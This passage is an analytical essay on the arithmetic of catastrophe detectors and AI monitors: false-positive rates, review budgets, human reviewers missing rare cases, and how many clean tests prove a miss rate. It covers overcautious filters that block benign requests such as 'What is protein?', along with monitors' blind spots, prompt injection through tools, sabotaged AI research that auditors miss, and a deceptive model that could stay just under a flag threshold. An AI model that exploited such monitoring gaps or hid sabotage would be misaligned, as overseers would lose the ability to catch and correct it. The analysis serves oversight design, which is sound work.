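Raising the threshold increases precision but lowers recall. In Pollanen's model, false positives eventually fall much faster than recall, so precision approaches 100%, but by then the system flags almost nothing. At its highest threshold, the detector in the table misses half of all catastrophes, and only about a third of its flags are correct.

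A better detector moves the two curves further apart. If catastrophic outputs had a mean score of 7 instead of 6, five nines of recall would produce about 8 million false flags a day instead of 100 million. But real scores may not follow bell curves, especially if the detector has a blind spot. Catastrophic outputs in a blind spot score about as low as ordinary ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a large part of all traffic.

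### The filters on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it accepted more false flags in exchange for higher recall. The company feared serious misuse of the model's hacking and biology skills, so separate classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the filters conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

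A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure cannot be compared directly with an f per output. If each session had 20 exchanges and each exchange was flagged independently, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. That would be five times the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for the narrower weapons filters.

Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to fire on some requests that were probably benign so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

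The flags were also spread unevenly around the 5% average. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because the filters kept intervening, and the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. A biologist may have most requests falsely flagged, while a user who never asks about biology or software security may have none.

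Later in June, Anthropic accepted more false flags in exchange for slightly higher recall. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the extra false flags came from guarding against a minor danger.

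Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. To reduce false flags, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The company describes the new classifier as better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and harmful applications, so this was more than a change of threshold. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured miss rate.

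Anthropic retuned the filters a second time with the next version in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Anthropic's coding tool to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of this drop came from a rule change, as the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the old one often was not. Anthropic still kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5, its less capable model.

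Cutting flags by 85% adds 0.8 of a nine, and cutting them by 60% adds 0.4. Both cuts made a large difference to users, but getting from f = 0.05% to a precision of one half in the running example would take 5.7 more nines.

The number of false flags also depends on what the filter is meant to catch. Anthropic wants its filters to allow benign uses such as debugging, installing security patches and analysing logs, so it counts a block on any of these as a false positive. In penetration testing, a security firm attacks a client's systems with permission. Anthropic counts a block on this as correct, because the same request could come from a criminal. For a catastrophe detector, nearly all blocks on penetration testing would also be false flags.

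### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

Researchers often summarise a classifier in a single number, F1, the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 depends on the mix of cases in the test because it includes precision. In the earlier test of 1,000 outputs, the detector had 90% recall, a 5% false-positive rate and 67% precision. On a balanced benchmark, where half the cases are harmful, the same detector would have 95% precision and an F1 of 0.92. At π = 10^-9, its precision would be about one in 56 million, and its F1 would be almost zero.

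*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows the effect in a test of AI monitors. The benchmark, from King's College London and other institutions, contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical plans by AI agents. A monitor reads the early steps of a plan, before anything openly wrong happens, and predicts whether it will end in an unethical act. In one case, a professor sets up an orderly grading process with a final review, which is later used to raise the marks of chosen students.

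The researchers report F1 on the balanced set and also Precision@π, which is the precision formula above with recall and f taken from the benchmark and π set to a realistic value. They use π = 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in records of real chatbot use, and concede that this is only the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. In their example, a detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity screens 100 queries, 8 of them malicious. It catches about 7 of the 8 but also flags about 9 of the 92 harmless queries, so only 44% of its flags are right.

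| Monitor | F1, balanced set | Miss rate (m) | Precision at π = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 of the four but by far the lowest precision at the 8% base rate. The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical plans and had at least 70% precision at that base rate. None of the seven monitors they compared met both conditions.

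F1 can even reward a monitor that flags everything. On a balanced set, such a monitor has a precision of one half and a recall of one, so its F1 is 0.667. The small model Gemma3-4B averaged exactly that score, well above gpt-oss-120B. In three of the five subject areas Gemma3-4B flagged every unethical plan, and its precision at the 8% base rate was 8%, the same as picking plans at random.

A base rate of 8% is still 80 million times the running example's. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false-positive rate of about 14%, so at π = 10^-9 only one in 160 million of its flags would be true. GPT-5.4's perfect precision means it raised no false flags on roughly 1,000 harmless plans. But a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and at π = 10^-9 its precision could be as low as one in 4 million. A benchmark of this size cannot distinguish such a monitor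 from one with nine nines of specificity.

The false-positive rate may also change outside the benchmark. Researchers wrote each pair of harmless and unethical plans in *PreAct-Bench* for the same task, so the two closely resemble each other, and a monitor would probably flag everyday traffic less often. But everyday traffic also contains many kinds of harmless output that no benchmark includes, which could raise the rate. A benchmark is useful for comparing how many known kinds of harm different detectors catch, but developers have to measure the false-positive rate on the traffic the detector will actually read.

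### What happens to precision as traffic grows

Pollanen's paper is about mass surveillance of people, but its arithmetic also applies to a detector that reads outputs. Its main example is a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern on at least 15 of them. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each fact, which gives five matches on average and about a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15. A city of a million innocent people therefore produces about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 particular facts is only about 3 × 10^-35, but the system flags a person for matching any 15 of the 1,000.

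Suppose the city also contains r true targets. To keep precision at or above a chosen level α, the screened population n must satisfy

n ≤ (1 − α)r(1 − m)/(αf).

With one target, perfect recall and α = one half, the limit is about 4,400 people. In a city of a million, precision is 1 in 227. With only one target among ten million people, it would fall to about 1 in 2,260.

This decay depends on the assumption, which Pollanen states explicitly, that the number of targets stays fixed or grows more slowly than the population. If targets remain a constant share π of the population, the population size N cancels out of the formula for precision, so a detector raises more flags on a trillion outputs than on a thousand but has the same precision.

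Both cases are plausible for AI. If catastrophic outputs come from the model's own tendencies, they should increase roughly in step with traffic, and precision stays the same. If they come from a small number of dangerous users while ordinary use grows, π falls as N rises. For example, if traffic doubles from 2.5 to 5 billion outputs a day while catastrophic outputs stay at 2.5 a day, precision halves. The highest permissible miss rate, t/(Nπ), stays the same because Nπ is unchanged. Growth in harmless traffic therefore requires more nines of specificity but no more nines of recall.

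In Pollanen's model, precision also falls as the system checks more facts about each person. If it checks 2,000 facts instead of 1,000 and keeps its threshold at 15 matches, an innocent person has ten matches on average, and the city's false alerts rise from 226 to about 83,000. A detector that counts suspicious details in an agent's work would have a similar problem as tasks get longer, unless developers raised its threshold accordingly.

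The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions. Pollanen treats each match as a yes or no, gives every fact the same small chance of matching, and assumes that people's matches are independent of one another. The independence assumption matters less for precision, because dependence would change how false alerts cluster but not their expected number, provided each person's chance of a false alert stays the same. Pollanen has not checked the predictions against real surveillance records.

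### What a false flag costs

Low precision may be acceptable if false flags cause little trouble. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is still worth having, and stopping one catastrophe may justify half a million false flags. How much trouble a false flag causes depends heavily on whether it leads to refusing an answer, running another automatic check or asking a person to read the output.

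The objection is often correct for refusals. Suppose that a false refusal costs the user a dollar's worth of time and a catastrophe does a billion dollars of damage. At f = 0.05%, stopping one catastrophe takes 500,000 false refusals, which cost $500,000, far less than the damage. But the cost of each additional nine matters more than the average cost. In the threshold table, going from two nines of recall to three costs $190 million per extra catastrophe stopped, which is still less than the damage. Going to four nines costs $11 billion per extra catastrophe stopped, and going to five costs $330 billion, so developers would stop at three, two short of the requirement. They would go to five only if a catastrophe did more than $330 billion of damage, which a pandemic easily could.

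That calculation also leaves out users who may switch models because refusals annoy them. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If they move to a model with weaker filters, some of the risk moves with them. Refusals have been a problem for developers even at rates much lower than 4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier version of Anthropic's weapons filters, found that they refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19. At 2.5 billion outputs a day, that rate would add 9.5 million refusals daily. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the additional refusals and computation limited the system's use in practice.

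Anthropic made false flags on Fable 5 less disruptive by giving the user a weaker model's answer, which it considers far better than an outright refusal. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and the company judged that many small annoyances were better than the delay.

An automatic second check disrupts the user much less than a refusal, because the user need not notice it. A first stage that only triggers a second check can therefore have very low precision. In the filters of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage uses very little compute to examine the model's internal activity during every exchange, and it passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. A second stage uses more compute to examine those and blocks only the ones it also classifies as harmful, which are the final 0.05%. Together, the two stages use less than a fortieth of the compute that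 the team's earlier single classifier needed to read every exchange. The cybersecurity filter on Opus 5 also has two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

A second check removes false flags but adds misses, because a cascade acts only on outputs that both stages flag. If each stage misses one catastrophic output in 100,000, the cascade misses about two in 100,000. For the cascade to reach five nines, every stage therefore needs more than five, including the one that uses the least compute. Both stages may also wrongly flag the same harmless outputs, such as answers to a vaccine researcher's questions about a dangerous virus. The second stage would then remove fewer false flags than its separate test results suggest.

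Further checks can be slower and more thorough because they have fewer outputs to examine. But to raise the precision of the remaining 1.25 million flags a day to one half, they would have to dismiss all but one in 500,000 of the false flags while keeping the true ones. If checking each flag used a dollar's worth of computing, checking them all would cost $1.25 million a day.

Human reading is by far the most expensive response to a flag. Without further automatic checks, people would have to read about 500,000 flags for every true one, far more than any review team could manage. Low precision also limits what an operator can reasonably do before someone reads the flag. When a flag is almost certainly false, an operator can justify replacing one answer with a weaker model's, but not closing the user's account or calling the police.

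## How many flags people can check, and how well

A review team can read only a limited number of flags a day, which caps the detector's acceptable false-positive rate. For a large chatbot, that cap is very low.

### From a review budget to a false-positive rate

Let B be the number of flags a team can read in a day, and N_day the number of outputs the detector judges in that day. When catastrophes are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the detector raises about fN_day of them. The team can keep up only if

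fN_day ≤ B, and therefore f ≤ B/N_day.

If people can check 1,000 flags a day from 2.5 billion outputs, f can be at most 4 × 10^-7, or 6.4 nines of specificity. Anthropic's weapons filters flag 0.05% of traffic, which is 1,250 times this limit. Developers can work out the limit without knowing the base rate π, because it does not appear in the formula.

The number of people needed for a given B depends on how long each flag takes to read. The radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) read 100 mammograms in about three hours, or 1.8 minutes each. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave their auditors 90 minutes for each transcript in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A short chat reply probably takes closer to 1.8 minutes to check, and an agent's day-long task closer to 90. The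 table assumes that each reader spends six hours of a shift on flags.

| Flags a day | Minutes per flag | Reading hours a day | Readers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 30 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 1.25 million | 1.8 | 37,500 | 6,250 |
| 1.25 million | 90 | 1.9 million | 312,500 |

Covering weekends with people who work five days a week adds another 40% to the staff needed. At the faster speed, reading all 1.25 million flags would take 8,750 people, which a very large company could conceivably hire. At the slower speed, it would take more than 400,000.

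Checking 1,000 flags a day is feasible at either speed, but that limit lowers recall. The very good detector described earlier, whose scores follow two bell curves, has a recall of 86% when its threshold lets through 1,000 false flags a day. Checking 10,000 a day would raise its recall to 94%, and checking 100,000 would raise it to 98%. It had to flag 100 million outputs a day to reach the running example's five nines of recall.

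### Ties at the top score

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that review capacity determines the false-positive rate in practice. A developer can choose the threshold from the detector's scores on harmless traffic alone, and the rate then stays the same however rare misuse is. Setting the threshold to reach a chosen precision would require knowing the base rate. The idea of tying the false-positive rate to review capacity comes from AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. An earlier experiment in that field assumed that people could audit 2% of a model's work.

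The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool, for instance in an email it opens. Each monitor rates how suspicious each transcript is, from 1 to 10, and the researchers measure how many harmful ones it catches while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and rated the agent's latest action, caught 94% of the split-up requests and 99.7% of the malicious instructions. But at ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a 10% flag rate would mean 250 million flags a day, so these figures can't be used to estimate recall at f = 4 × 10^-7.

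Some monitors had no threshold that met even the 10% budget. A monitor that scores transcripts from 1 to 10 cannot rank the ones it gives a 10. If a share φ of harmless transcripts gets the top score, every threshold that flags anything flags all of those transcripts, so f ≥ φ. Pramod and colleagues call φ the saturation floor.

On the malicious instructions, a monitor that used the same language model but rated the intent behind the messages had a floor of 63%. Another, which saw what users and tools sent to the agent but none of its replies, had a floor of 86%. The harmless transcripts in this group also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent refuses to follow, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction rather than to what the agent does will also give many of them the top score.

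Even a far smaller floor is enough to give a large deployment more top-scoring outputs than its reviewers can read. If one harmless output in 100,000 gets the top score of 10, then 25,000 of them tie every day, and a team that can read 1,000 has to pick among them at random. The team reads 4% of the ties, so it misses at least 96% of catastrophes even if every catastrophe scores a 10. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless transcripts would almost certainly contain no such case, so developers would get no warning. Averaging five ratings helps somewhat because it gives 46 possible values instead of 10, but harmless outputs that get a 10 all five times still tie with the catastrophes that do.

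Reviewers also need the flag to mark the right moment. On the split-up requests, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts within the 10% budget. But their first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. A person who opened the transcript at that point might find nothing wrong and dismiss a correct flag.

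### Screening in stages

Developers would struggle to build a single detector that is cheap enough to read 2.5 billion outputs a day and precise enough to flag only 1,000 of them. They can instead use a two-stage filter like Anthropic's, in which a more expensive model checks what a cheap one flags, and have people read whatever the second model flags. Anthropic searches its own traffic by narrowing it down in a similar way.

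Much of a monitor's cost comes from rereading. Pramod and colleagues model the cost of a monitor that reads each message in a 70-message transcript once. If the messages are about equally long, a monitor that rereads the conversation so far at every message reads about 35 times as much text. Developers can afford this rereading for the small share of traffic that a first filter picks out.

For two automatic stages followed by people, the rates are

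f = f₁ × f₂ and recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

Here f is the share of harmless outputs that reaches people, and f₂ is the second stage's false-positive rate on the harmless outputs that the first stage flagged. The second and third stages have recall r₂ and r₃ on the catastrophic outputs that reach them. The example below uses invented but plausible rates, chosen so that people receive exactly 1,000 false flags a day.

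| Stage | Share of harmless outputs flagged | Harmless outputs left, per day | Recall at this stage | Catastrophic outputs left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | | 2.5 billion | | 1,000 |
| Cheap filter | 0.1% | 2.5 million | 99% | 990 |
| Costlier model | 0.04% | 1,000 | 95% | 941 |
| People | 10% | 100 | 90% | 846 |

The three stages together miss 154 of every 1,000 catastrophes, so their combined recall is less than one nine. The first filter misses 10 of the 154, the more expensive model about 50, and the people 94. A perfect first filter would reduce the total missed by fewer than 10.

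The example may underestimate false positives, because both models may wrongly flag the same outputs. Multiplying their separately measured false-positive rates is correct only if the two models make errors independently. Suppose developers measured the second model's 0.04% rate on ordinary traffic, but it flags 4% of the 2.5 million harmless outputs that the filter flagged. People would then get 100,000 flags a day instead of 1,000.

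Shared misses have the opposite effect. If the stages miss the same catastrophes, the extra stages lose fewer than their separate miss rates suggest. But the chain still misses at least as many as its worst stage would alone.

For three equally good stages to reach five nines together, each could miss only about three catastrophes in a million, and it is implausible that people could be that reliable. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the second stage block an output and having people decide only what happens next, such as whether to close the account or call the police. Their mistakes may then let a dangerous user carry on, but won't release the output. In the example, this would cause only 1,000 false refusals a day, which is trivial for a service of that size. The two automatic stages together would still need to reach five nines.

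### What careful readers catch

The 90% recall assumed for people may be far too high for long technical transcripts. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether people can detect sabotage in AI safety research. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first carried out ten new research projects as well as possible, then produced twelve sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a wrong conclusion.

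Twenty-five auditors with varying experience completed 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged projects and 49 of honest ones. They knew the chance of sabotage was one half. They had the complete research log, audits written by an AI model, their own AI assistants, and as much computing as they wanted for rerunning experiments. After 90 minutes of active work, each auditor stated a probability that the project was sabotaged.

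The auditors did barely better than guessing. If a flag means a stated sabotage probability of at least 50%, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 honest ones. The table shows other thresholds and the precision each would give if 1% of projects were sabotaged.

| Stated probability needed for a flag | Sabotaged projects flagged, of 55 | Honest projects flagged, of 49 | Precision if 1% are sabotaged |
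|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 | 17 | 1.6% |
| 54% | 28 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 12 | 10 | 1.1% |

If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged, picking projects at random would give a precision of 1%. Auditors using the 50% threshold would flag about 55 of the sabotaged projects and 3,435 of the honest ones, so a flag from them multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.6. If equally accurate reviewers received 1,000 false flags and 2.5 true ones a day, they would confirm about 350 of the false flags and 1.4 of the true ones.

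Their explanations were weaker still. The auditors fully identified an act of sabotage in only 17% of the cases where they could have done so, and in 22 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects they found none of it, even partially. Spending longer on a project helped a little at most. After 30 minutes, auditors had a 51% chance of giving a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one. After 90 minutes the chance was 59%, but the difference could easily be luck. Auditors also showed no clear improvement with practice.

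The test was hard because the saboteur knew the honest result in advance and honest research contains mistakes that look much like sabotage. Instructions for making a nerve agent should be far easier to recognise. One person also produced all the sabotage, and people who expected 1% sabotage instead of 50% would behave differently, so Shenoy and colleagues offer the 1.6% as an illustration, not a forecast. But the study is a fair warning about the catastrophes that are hardest to recognise, those in which a capable agent hides harm in competent-looking work.

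AI auditors may already do this job better than people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked a sabotaged project above an honest one about 74% and 73% of the time, without being able to run experiments. The gap between them and the human auditors could be due to chance, and neither group was good enough to detect rare sabotage. Still, the result suggests that people should not automatically make the final decision on a flag.

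### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using volunteers who searched pictures for a target object. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same tendency in people trained to inspect luggage, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

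To test this on doctors at work, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. About 0.3% of the hospital's screening cases had cancer, and the planted ones raised this only to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 planted cases in one sitting, so half the cases they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the second was an experiment, but one would expect them to try harder with patients they believed were real.

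For even rarer targets, the best evidence comes from a phone game in which players search luggage. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from the game and found that the detection rate fell with the logarithm of a target's frequency. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each kind of item, so a reviewer who regularly sees requests about explosives could still overlook a kind of catastrophe that comes up once a year.

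Readers seem to change their threshold when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably decline. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. A reviewer who gets used to false flags therefore behaves like a detector with a raised threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

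Flag reviewers would face the same conditions. With 2.5 true flags among 1,000, about 0.25% of what they read would be catastrophic, close to the rate of cancer in breast screening. If the same 2.5 true flags were spread among 1.25 million, and a company hired 6,250 readers per shift to check them all, each reader would see a true one about once in 2,500 shifts, or roughly every ten years. No experiment has tested a rate close to that low. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%.

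We can be less sure that the effect carries over from pictures to transcripts, which none of these experiments used. Searching a picture takes seconds, and some misses happen because people stop looking too soon. A reviewer who has to read a whole transcript and write down a reason has less chance to stop early. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, which long transcripts could easily make worse.

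Feedback could determine the direction of the effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories drifted the other way and broadened the rare category. Reviewers who never learn the outcome of their decisions might therefore flag too much. Those whose escalations keep coming back as false alarms learn from nearly all their feedback to expect nothing. The second situation seems more likely in a company that watches its review costs.

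Until someone runs the experiment on transcripts, it would be prudent to plan for reviewers who miss about 30% of the catastrophes they read. In the three-stage example, this lowers overall recall from 85% to 66%. If reviewers had the research auditors' 55% recall, overall recall would be 51%.

### Keeping reviewers alert with planted cases

Airports deal with the problem through Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to train and monitor staff.

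Planted cases may also improve detection directly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for rare letters among similar ones and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. But when students searched for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes that resembled the planted letter, which may explain the result. A company that plants only requests for pathogens should not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting sabotaged code.

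The evidence from other settings is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, but asking them which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there, did. The effect returned as soon as they had to decide whether the chosen item was a target, which flag reviewers also have to decide.

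Planted cases would be useful for measurement even if they did nothing for alertness. Evans and colleagues suggested using them for routine quality checks. A team that plants 20 cases a day among 1,000 flags spends 2% of its reading time on them and gets 7,300 test results a year, enough for a good estimate of how often its reviewers miss the kinds of catastrophe it plants. The planted cases have to look real, as they did to the radiologists, none of whom reported recognising one. They would also raise the share of catastrophic cases from 0.25% to about 2%. In the trials the students saw, between a sixth and a quarter were planted, a much larger share, so the benefit for alertness might be small.

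### Ways to spend a fixed budget

Suppose that the detector with two bell curves flags 0.05% of harmless outputs, or 1.25 million a day, and catches nearly all of the 2.5 daily catastrophes. The team can read 1,000 flags a day. If it picks them at random, it finds a catastrophe about once every 500 days. Reading the 1,000 flags with the highest scores finds 86% of the catastrophes, or about two a day. That is about a thousand times as many, provided that the scores rank catastrophes near the top.

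Reading fewer flags more than once can be better still. If a single reader recognises 70% of the catastrophes among the top 1,000 flags, the team finds 60% of all catastrophes. Suppose the team instead gives each of the top 500 flags to two people and escalates a flag if either reader judges it to be a catastrophe. The top 500 contain 82% of all catastrophes. If the readers' misses are independent, together they recognise 91% of those, so the team finds 75% of the total. Even if each reader missed half of the catastrophes the other missed, the team would find 70%. Double reading also produces more false escalations, because either reader can raise one.

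The research audits also favored several short reviews over one long one. Three reports, each written by a different person after 30 minutes, together identified 39% of the major acts of sabotage, while one report written after 90 minutes identified 25%. That comparison assumes somebody can tell the correct suggestions from the wrong ones. Becker and colleagues note that double reading, breast-screening researchers' old remedy for the low-prevalence effect, has not always reduced it in experiments.

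A team that reads only the top scores never learns what lies below them. An attacker or a deceptive model that can predict the scores can stay just under the cut-off and be sure that nobody will look. The team should therefore use some of its readings on lower scores. Moving 100 of the 1,000 readings away from the top scores lowers the share of catastrophes in the pile only slightly, from 85.7% to 85.2%, because the last hundred flags on the list contain very few.

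Using those 100 readings on a plain random sample of unflagged outputs would be a poor way to find catastrophes. If a blind spot hid a tenth of all catastrophes, or one every four days, the team would find one about once in 270,000 years. It would do better to choose outputs that a different kind of detector rates as suspicious, or that come from accounts with earlier flags. If the team also records how likely each output was to be chosen, the same readings can help estimate the miss rate.

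## What a test without failures can prove

Developers who need a miss rate of 10^-5 could try to demonstrate it by running the detector on outputs known to be catastrophic and counting the misses. Even if the detector misses none, its true miss rate could still be well above zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the detector catches all n cases in a test, and that the cases are independent draws from the catastrophes it will face in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

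(1 − m)^n = 0.05, and therefore m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 JAMA article. If 100 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, as many as 3% of all patients might still get it. By the same rule, a bound of 10^-5 on the miss rate requires about 300,000 catastrophic cases without a miss.

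If the detector misses k of the n cases, the exact bound U is the solution of

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the chance of k or fewer misses when the miss rate is U. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above.

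| Bound on m to demonstrate | Cases needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

A detector that only just meets the requirement, with a miss rate of exactly 10^-5, has only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires 300,000 cases without a miss. A detector with six nines has a 74% chance, and it would need almost seven nines for a 95% chance. Developers can raise the six-nines detector's chance to 92% by planning to allow one miss, but the test then needs 474,000 cases.

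Real traffic cannot supply 300,000 catastrophic outputs. The running example has 1,000 a year, so collecting that many would take 300 years, even if developers found every one. Developers would have to write or generate most of the cases, and people would have to confirm that each one is catastrophic. At 90 minutes per case, the time the research auditors had for each project, the confirmation would take 450,000 hours, or a year's work for about 225 people.

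### When a clean result is strong evidence

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur asks how much a test without failures should change our beliefs. The paper is about tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful outputs, but its mathematics also applies to a detector if we count each miss as a failure, so that the failure rate p is the miss rate m.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, a high failure rate p and a lower, acceptable one cp, with c between 0 and 1. A clean result in n independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

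Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − cp)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no failures on all 520 gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher rate a 44% chance afterwards.

A test's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds within a fixed budget. Kaur defines one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. When the set of prompts is fixed, a result with no failures is the strongest evidence of safety the test can give, and rescoring or regrouping the results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling.

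Two theorems follow. Let τ be the factor to which a clean result must reduce the odds of the high rate, and n_max the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford. The boundary is at

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (n_max(1 − c)).

The first theorem guarantees that, for any failure rate above p_min, developers can meet the standard with a number of clean trials they can run, and they can calculate that number before they start. The second theorem rules this out for any rate below p_min, however varied the prompts. If developers can run 100,000 trials, the lower rate is half the higher one (c = 0.5), and the standard only requires halving the odds (τ = 0.5), then p_min is about 1.4 × 10^-5. A miss rate of 10^-5 is slightly below that, so 100,000 clean trials would not meet the standard.

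Halving the odds is a weak standard. Kaur derives τ from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds must fall a hundredfold. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed to distinguish each failure rate from half that rate.

| Reduction in the odds | p = 10^-2 | p = 10^-3 | p = 10^-4 | p = 10^-5 |
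|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a missed catastrophe were a million times as bad as a delay, five nines would take about 2.8 million clean cases. But the boundary is less exact than it looks, because the limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and comparing p with a rate near zero instead of p/2 would halve every number in the table. A test within that limit could then just meet the weakest standard for five nines. Each further nine takes ten times as many trials regardless of these choices.

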